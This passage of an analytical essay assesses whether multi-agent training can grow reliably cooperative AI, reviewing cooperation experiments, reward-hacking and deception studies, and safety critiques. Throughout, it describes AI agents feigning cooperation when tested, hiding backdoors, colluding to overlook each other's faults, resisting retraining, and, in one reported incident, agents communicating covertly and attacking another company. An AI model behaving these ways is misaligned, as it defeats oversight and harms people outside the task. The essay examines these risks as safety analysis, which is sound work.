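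The researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games under prompts that asked for cooperative and persuasive reasoning. The games had stories about topics such as climate policy and vaccines. The researchers kept only the cases in which an agent chose to cooperate and justified it by the common good, whatever the other team had done, and discarded any reasoning based on retaliation. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to imitate the remaining cases.

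In stories that had not appeared in training, teams of five ordinary Qwen3 agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one member with a trained agent raised this to 62.2%, and teams made up entirely of trained agents reached 95.6%. Several checks support the researchers' view that the arguments did the work:

- When the trained agent could only announce its vote, without giving reasons, teams cooperated in 38% of rounds instead of 62%.
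- Five agents that had received the same kind of training on general reasoning problems cooperated in only 31%.
- Trained Qwen3 agents also raised cooperation among models from other developers.

In the second game, Sugarscape, a hundred agents move over a grid and need both sugar and spice to survive, but each uses up one of the two much faster. They meet in pairs, negotiate a trade and can then break their promise. The researchers gave all the agents a prompt that described a self-interested exploiter. In a population of trained agents, 91.5% of encounters led to a completed trade, compared with 21.6% in a population of ordinary agents. Of the trained agents, 85% avoided starvation, compared with 13% of the ordinary ones.

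The result is good evidence that a language model can carry cooperative habits from one game to another, which no experiment on agents trained from scratch had shown so clearly. It is weaker evidence that the agents are disposed to care about others. An agent in Sugarscape needs partners to stay alive, so completing trades benefits even a selfish agent, and the trained agents were about three times as rich at death. The researchers also measured how far each agent's stated identity moved from self-interest towards altruism, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the trained agents moved by only 0.046.

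The comparison also paired trained agents only with each other. When they made up 20% to 50% of a population with neutral partners, their trades with those partners succeeded about 80% of the time. Trades between two neutral agents succeeded 35% of the time with no trained agents in the population, and 35%, 30% and 38% of the time when the trained share was 20%, 40% and 50%. An agent that can address its whole team changes the others' behaviour much more than one that meets them one at a time.

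Some of the trained agent's influence lasted after it was replaced. A team with one trained member reached 92.6% cooperation, which fell to 64.3% when the researchers replaced that member with an ordinary agent. The team could still see the results of earlier rounds, which the trained agent had helped produce, so part of the remaining cooperation may have been a response to that good record.

Agents that never retaliate can also be exploited. A team that keeps cooperating against one that always defects loses 150 points over the ten rounds, while the defectors gain 150. Defecting in return would halve the loss. Baker avoided producing such agents for this reason. Training all agents to forgive is also less attractive if rival developers can release agents that don't.

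Hsing and colleagues' method is closer to specifying behaviour than to growing it. The game supplied situations, but the researchers decided in advance what a good answer looked like and removed answers that didn't fit. The same procedure could also train agents to undermine cooperation. When the researchers repeated it with arguments for defection as a control, one agent trained this way lowered cooperation in a group of ordinary Llama agents from 62% to 13%.

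### When the training world rewards cheating

Environments can worsen a model's character without anybody choosing bad examples. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences, and the models became more deceptive as they became more successful. The competition rewarded approval rather than deception, but misleading the audience was one way to win approval. Muir's breeding problem was similar, in that selecting for a score favors whatever raises it. This matters for proposals to train agents in worlds with markets and elections, since a market rewards a reputation for honesty only where buyers can find out that they were misled.

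In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers trained models on tasks that could be passed by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in situations unrelated to the tasks. When an agent trained from scratch finds a loophole, like the CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level, it learns something about that game. A language model has already learned something about what kinds of people cheat, which may be why training it on a narrow dishonest act can affect other parts of its character.

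If that explanation is right, the effects of cooperative training may spread further in language models than in other agents, as the move from the team game to Sugarscape suggests. The effects of a mistake in the training world may spread further too. For example, if a model could earn the reward Agarwal proposes for sustained cooperation by only appearing cooperative, it might learn to pretend in other settings.

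## Is a grown disposition reliable enough to count as alignment?

An agent that carries a cooperative habit from one game to another is still far from trustworthy enough to make important decisions. The fifth premise of the argument for growing cooperation is that the disposition survives later training and increases in the agents' power. Even if it does, it could benefit the wrong parties or fail too often.

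### What alignment would require

An aligned agent would care about what people want, including people who are not its partners and cannot repay it. It would let people stop, retrain or replace it even when it would rather continue. It would also fail very rarely when the stakes are high, because a rate of betrayal that is harmless in an orchard game would be unacceptable in an agent that runs a hospital's pharmacy.

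Success in a social dilemma is weak evidence on all three counts. The agents in Harvest spared apples for each other, but nobody asked them to give up a plan because a person objected. The test with human partners used a cooking game that gave both sides the same reward.

Softmax's researchers reject part of this standard. One reader wanted AI that accepts correction and follows a specification precisely, and could not see how simulated worlds would produce it. Shear agreed that they could not produce an AI that matches a fixed specification, and said this was intentional. He thinks any written account of goodness is a simplified model that will fail in situations far from those its writers considered. He also thinks people will sooner or later give a very powerful, obedient AI a bad command. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, he compares handing out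 such AI to handing out atomic bombs, and argues that only an AI that cares about people would refuse a bad command.

Agarwal extends the idea of correction from a single user to a network of people, institutions and AI systems whose values keep changing. A hundred years ago, many people would have called beating a child obviously good parenting, so an AI that still held their values would now do harm. Agarwal nevertheless considers it important that operators can shut an AI down.

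An agent could refuse a harmful order and still let people switch it off. But an agent that trusts its own judgement enough to refuse orders may also judge that its retraining is a mistake. Neither Shear nor Agarwal explains how a training world would teach agents to refuse harmful orders without also teaching them to resist correction.

### Predicting what a complex world will produce

Hubinger first assesses his two-step procedure, a cooperative environment followed by an inspection, for outer alignment, meaning whether people would like the agent that performs best in the training environment. With a written reward, people can at least read the formula. But when many agents learn together, the best behaviour for each depends on what the others do, and Hubinger thinks it is very hard to work out where they will end up, especially in an environment as complex as the one in which humans evolved.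 Like one of Ngo's readers, he notes that agents might follow instructions only to gain resources.

Inner alignment then depends on whether training reaches the environment's best behaviour or gets stuck in a worse equilibrium. In Vinitsky and colleagues' harvest game, for example, some populations settled on a colour of berry that none of their members preferred. Developers would rely on inspection to catch such failures. Hubinger thinks it plausible that they would notice an agent that pursues a stand-in for the intended goal, like the CoinRun agent. He thinks that to prevent deception, they would probably have to build the checks into training before an agent learns to deceive. But an agent trained against a detector may learn to avoid detection.

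More recent inspection tools have similar limits. In an interview presented by Qureshi, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans discusses activation oracles, models that describe in words what another model is computing. They can recover information that a model is hiding, but they also make up explanations. They may be able to show that a malicious backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) is active, but Evans is less optimistic that they can find an inactive one. An agent that would stop cooperating only once it had enough power resembles a model with an inactive backdoor.

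Hubinger adds that training in complex worlds could be expensive, particularly if it involves the real world, and that the features that make a world safe may also make it harder to simulate. A developer racing competitors might leave those features out.

### Agents that cooperate with each other but not with us

Hubinger also considers a more selective approach, in which developers identify what made our ancestors cooperative and reproduce only that. He warns that even if they succeeded, the agents might cooperate with each other but not much with us, just as people might not be very cooperative with aliens.

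The story behind the prisoner's dilemma illustrates the problem. Police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or testify against the other. Silence counts as cooperation, and both suspects do well if neither testifies. The payoff table leaves out the police, who lose their case, and the public. Similarly, two sellers who agree to keep their prices high are cooperating at the expense of their customers.

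Human oversight may depend on AI agents reporting each other's faults. When a developer uses one model to check another's work, reporting a fault is a defection against the other model. Agents that have learned to reciprocate could end up overlooking each other's mistakes.

Concern for a partner can make an agent more willing to harm outsiders. Suppose two agents can make a deal that gives each of them 2 points and makes an outsider lose 6. An agent that ignores its partner's gain will refuse if it weights the outsider's loss at more than 1/3 of its own. If it also counts its partner's gain at 70% of its own, the deal is worth 3.4 points to it before the outsider's loss, so it will refuse only if that weight is above about 0.57. Training that makes agents care more about each other therefore also has to make them care much more about everyone else, or they may accept deals like this one.

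In the Melting Pot contest, agents from one team worked together to remove a bot and share its land. In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, though the company had meant to keep them apart. Together they attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which was not part of their assigned task.

### Selection after release

In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will favour selfish AI whatever careful developers do. He points out that natural selection can work without genes, as long as designs vary and those that do better get copied more. Companies will run many kinds of agents, keep the ones that perform well and imitate their rivals' best designs. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one whose rule is "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better and never needs to do worse.

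Hendrycks expects competition to weaken the human checks too. A company whose AI has made successful advertisements for a year will hand it the whole campaign, because reviewing every step would make the company slower than its competitors. People then do less and less of the selecting. Some developers may build altruistic agents, but he expects less altruistic ones to displace them.

A small earnings advantage is enough for agents that bend the rules to spread through an altruistic population. Suppose that users copy agents in proportion to what they earn, and that rule-benders earn 5% more per round than the others. If rule-benders start as 1% of the population, they will make up half of it after about 94 rounds. Each altruistic agent can keep its disposition unchanged while the altruists' share of the population shrinks.

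Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour, not motives. By his definition, an AI that automates a task and leaves a person without a job is often behaving selfishly, even if nothing in the system intends that result. This makes his conclusion easier to defend but less alarming than it sounds, since any popular machine does some of what he predicts. But agents without hostile motives can still do great harm if competition removes their restraints.

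Softmax draws the opposite lesson from evolution, which has repeatedly produced cooperation in bodies, animal groups and human societies. Hendrycks accepts that evolution can produce altruism, as in ants, but denies that the conditions for it hold in AI development. The two claims are compatible. A lion's cells cooperate even when the lion kills another lion's cubs, and a society of AI agents could likewise cooperate internally while harming outsiders.

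A stronger reply is that people can change what selection rewards. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, the same selection pressure removed cooperation from games without institutions and produced nearly full cooperation in games with contracts or mediators. Hendrycks himself proposes institutions that encourage cooperation, constraints on agents, and careful design of their motives. With the numbers above, rule-bending stops being an advantage once the average penalty exceeds 5% of a round's earnings. If the authorities catch only 1% of violations, each penalty must exceed five rounds' earnings. So the disagreement is largely about whether governments and companies will set up such penalties and detect enough violations before the careless designs spread.

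### How easily cooperation disappears in training

An agent can also lose a disposition it has learned. In *Oases of Cooperation*, Barnett and Burden (2022) searched for settings that produce cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with standard payoffs. They trained pairs of agents with two common algorithms, DQN and PPO, and varied the discount factor and the learning rate, which sets how much an agent's network changes after each batch of experience.

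When the agents played 100 rounds and saw the whole history, DQN agents learned to defect all the time and PPO agents most of the time. Ending the game at a random point did not produce cooperation, though the limit of 100 rounds still left a last possible round from which backward induction could start. Barnett and Burden found cooperation only when they showed agents just the last one or five rounds, and then only in a few combinations of settings. PPO agents that saw one round cooperated at a learning rate of 0.000001 and a discount factor of 0.9. At a learning rate of 0.00001, one agent learned tit-for-tat and the other learned to defect, so both mostly defected.

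A tenfold change in the learning rate is large, and some of the differences may be due to chance, since training runs with identical settings can produce different behavior. But a similar jump occurred between closer settings. The researchers trained single agents against a partner that played tit-for-tat until a random round and then defected forever. The PPO agent whose choices most resembled tit-for-tat had a learning rate of 0.0001 and a discount factor of 0.96. At 0.0003 and 0.95, the agent's choices had no relation to tit-for-tat. Developers usually choose these settings to make training fast and stable, and could cause a similar change in behavior without noticing.

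Barnett and Burden also tested whether cooperation survives later training. They trained agents with a fixed partner for 200 iterations, then trained two of these agents together for another 200:

| Algorithm | Fixed partner in early training | What happened when the agents trained together |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Tit-for-tat | Cooperation collapsed almost at once into constant defection |
| DQN | Tit-for-tat, then defection | Unstable, with more defection than cooperation |
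| PPO | Tit-for-tat | Slightly more cooperation than defection throughout |
| PPO | Tit-for-tat, then defection | Cooperation in about 90% of sampled situations, but no longer like tit-for-tat |

In the last case the agents kept cooperating but lost the habit of retaliating, so a defector could have exploited them. Developers who measured only how often the agents cooperated would have seen an improvement. These were small networks in a game with two moves, and a larger model might keep more of what it learned early. Ngo argues that brief later training leaves early drives intact, but this does not settle the matter, because the later training here was as long as the early training.

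Later training that rewards winning puts more pressure on a cooperative disposition, because it reinforces whatever scores higher, including betrayal in a known last round. Agarwal warns against training agents to win at any cost, yet Softmax offers players in its ranked leagues an optimiser that searches for improvements to their agents. If the cooperation and negotiation skills agents learn there "carry into the real world", as the company claims, the habits that a ranking rewards may carry over too.

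Shear wants to train agents on every kind of social situation, including forming teams, breaking them up and changing the rules, and then fine-tune them for a particular use, as developers do with language models. The broad training would teach agents to work out what others want and how groups change their goals. Both a good partner and a swindler need these skills, so whether an agent cares about anyone would depend heavily on the fine-tuning.

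### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer tests an agent in 3,000 situations where it could betray someone, and it never does. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

A system with a 0.1% chance of failing each independent trial has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, when no failures are observed, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

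| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a million decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last two columns give the worst case consistent with the test results, and the true failure rate may be zero. If one trial fails, the developer would need about 4,700 trials to rule out failure rates above 0.1%.

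Even the last row is not good enough for failures that nobody can undo. To keep the chance of any such failure in a million decisions below 1%, the failure rate would have to be below one in 100 million. A developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure to establish that by testing alone.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 trials consist of 30 situations repeated 100 times each, and the agent responds the same way every time, the developer has only 30 independent trials. The test then rules out a failure rate above about 10% in new situations, not 0.1%. In real use, thousands of copies of one model could also make the same mistake on the same day.

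No number of trials will expose an agent that feigns cooperation whenever it believes it is being tested. Our sense of who is trustworthy doesn't help either. *Reasons not to trust AI* points out that most people become nervous when they lie, and that we have evolved to notice. There is no reason to expect an AI to show these signs, and developers train it to act like a person and appear trustworthy.

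### Cancer, coups and an immune system

Shear accepts that some agents will go wrong, comparing the failures of organic alignment to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups. In his account, every agent has to keep aligning itself constantly, and any step can go wrong. A body survives because most cells try to stay aligned and are good at it, and because an immune system deals with those that go wrong. He regards an AI that tries to take over everything as already cancerous, because unlimited growth is a form of cancer. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he describes a good future in which some AIs turn to crime and an AI police force tracks them down.

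Under this picture, developers no longer have to show that every agent is reliable, as long as failures stay small and other agents contain them. One critic suggested that organic alignment might lead to fewer large failures but more small ones, though Shear has not put it that way.

The same critic objected that the outcome then depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If it is, the immune system may offer only a false sense of security. Suppose that each rogue agent turns into k rogue agents per round, by copying itself or corrupting others, and that the police remove a share d of them each round. The number of rogues shrinks only if k(1 − d) is below 1. The police must therefore remove more than half of the rogues each round if k = 2, more than 90% if k = 10, and more than 99% if k = 100. Software copies itself far faster than cells divide, and a single rogue with access to a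 weapon might do serious harm without copying itself.

In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, interviewer Patrick McKenzie mentioned cancer as a case where the comparison with the body breaks down, since a cancer cell spreads its own genes at the body's expense. The body's defences also did not evolve to protect outsiders. Another commenter worried that AI agents could come to see people as parasites on the larger whole, and that an immune system made of such agents would then attack us. The commenter also objected that organic alignment can fail on a very large scale, citing Stalin and Mao as leaders whom ordinary human societies produced.

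Roman (2021) shows that methods that promote cooperation among learning agents also unavoidably make them more vulnerable to malicious ones, but that the trade-off is not severe, because a small risk can bring exponentially large returns from cooperation. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an agent that cooperates once with an unknown partner risks 1 point, by getting 0 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. If the partner cooperates too, the agent gains 2 points over mutual defection and can use that gain to cover larger risks later. Roman tests a training method based on this trade-off in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt. The argument is encouraging for repeated dealings in which each betrayal does little harm, but it does not help when the first betrayal could leave no chance to recover.

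Shear's other safeguard is continual realignment. He compares an AI's relationship with people to a family, which stays together only because its members keep renewing their ties. Agarwal compares it to a marriage, which would fail if the couple honoured their vows only as they understood them on the first day. Continual realignment could correct mistakes that no test had found. But a family can break up, and each member needs some power to object. People would need the power to correct AI agents throughout, even after the agents became more capable than people.

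### Rewards have some of the same gaps

Developers who specify rewards or learn them from human feedback face many of these problems too. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. An agent that pleases its human judges may be an opportunist, and 3,000 clean trials prove no more about it than about an agent from a simulated society. Hendrycks's argument applies to any agent that companies can copy, however its developers trained it.

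In Qureshi's interview, Evans regards current chatbots as a success for existing alignment techniques because they are broadly useful and helpful, but he thinks future systems that make more important decisions will need to be far more reliable. In his research he has found subtle failures in models already on sale. For example, Anthropic's model Claude gave different estimates of the chance that the AI investment bubble will burst, depending on what else the user had mentioned.

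But human feedback brings people into training from the start, as judges of the agent's behaviour, whereas Softmax's plan brings them in last. Developers who reward particular behaviour can also find the reward that produced a mistake and change it. If a society of a thousand agents produces the mistake, the developers may not know which rule to change, or what else the change will affect.

One argument for growing cooperation is that agents in a population practise dealing with partners who lie, retaliate or have different goals, while a chatbot trained with one user at a time does not. Shear observes that current language models handle group conversations badly because they have had little practice in judging when to join in. Developers can also combine the two methods, for example by training a model on human feedback and then giving it practice in mixed groups of people and agents.

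Combining safeguards adds more safety when they fail for different reasons. If an agent misbehaves in one decision in a thousand, and outside monitors independently miss one misdeed in a thousand, about one decision in a million leads to undetected harm. If the agent misbehaves just as often, but only when it can tell that the monitors will miss it, one decision in a thousand leads to undetected harm.
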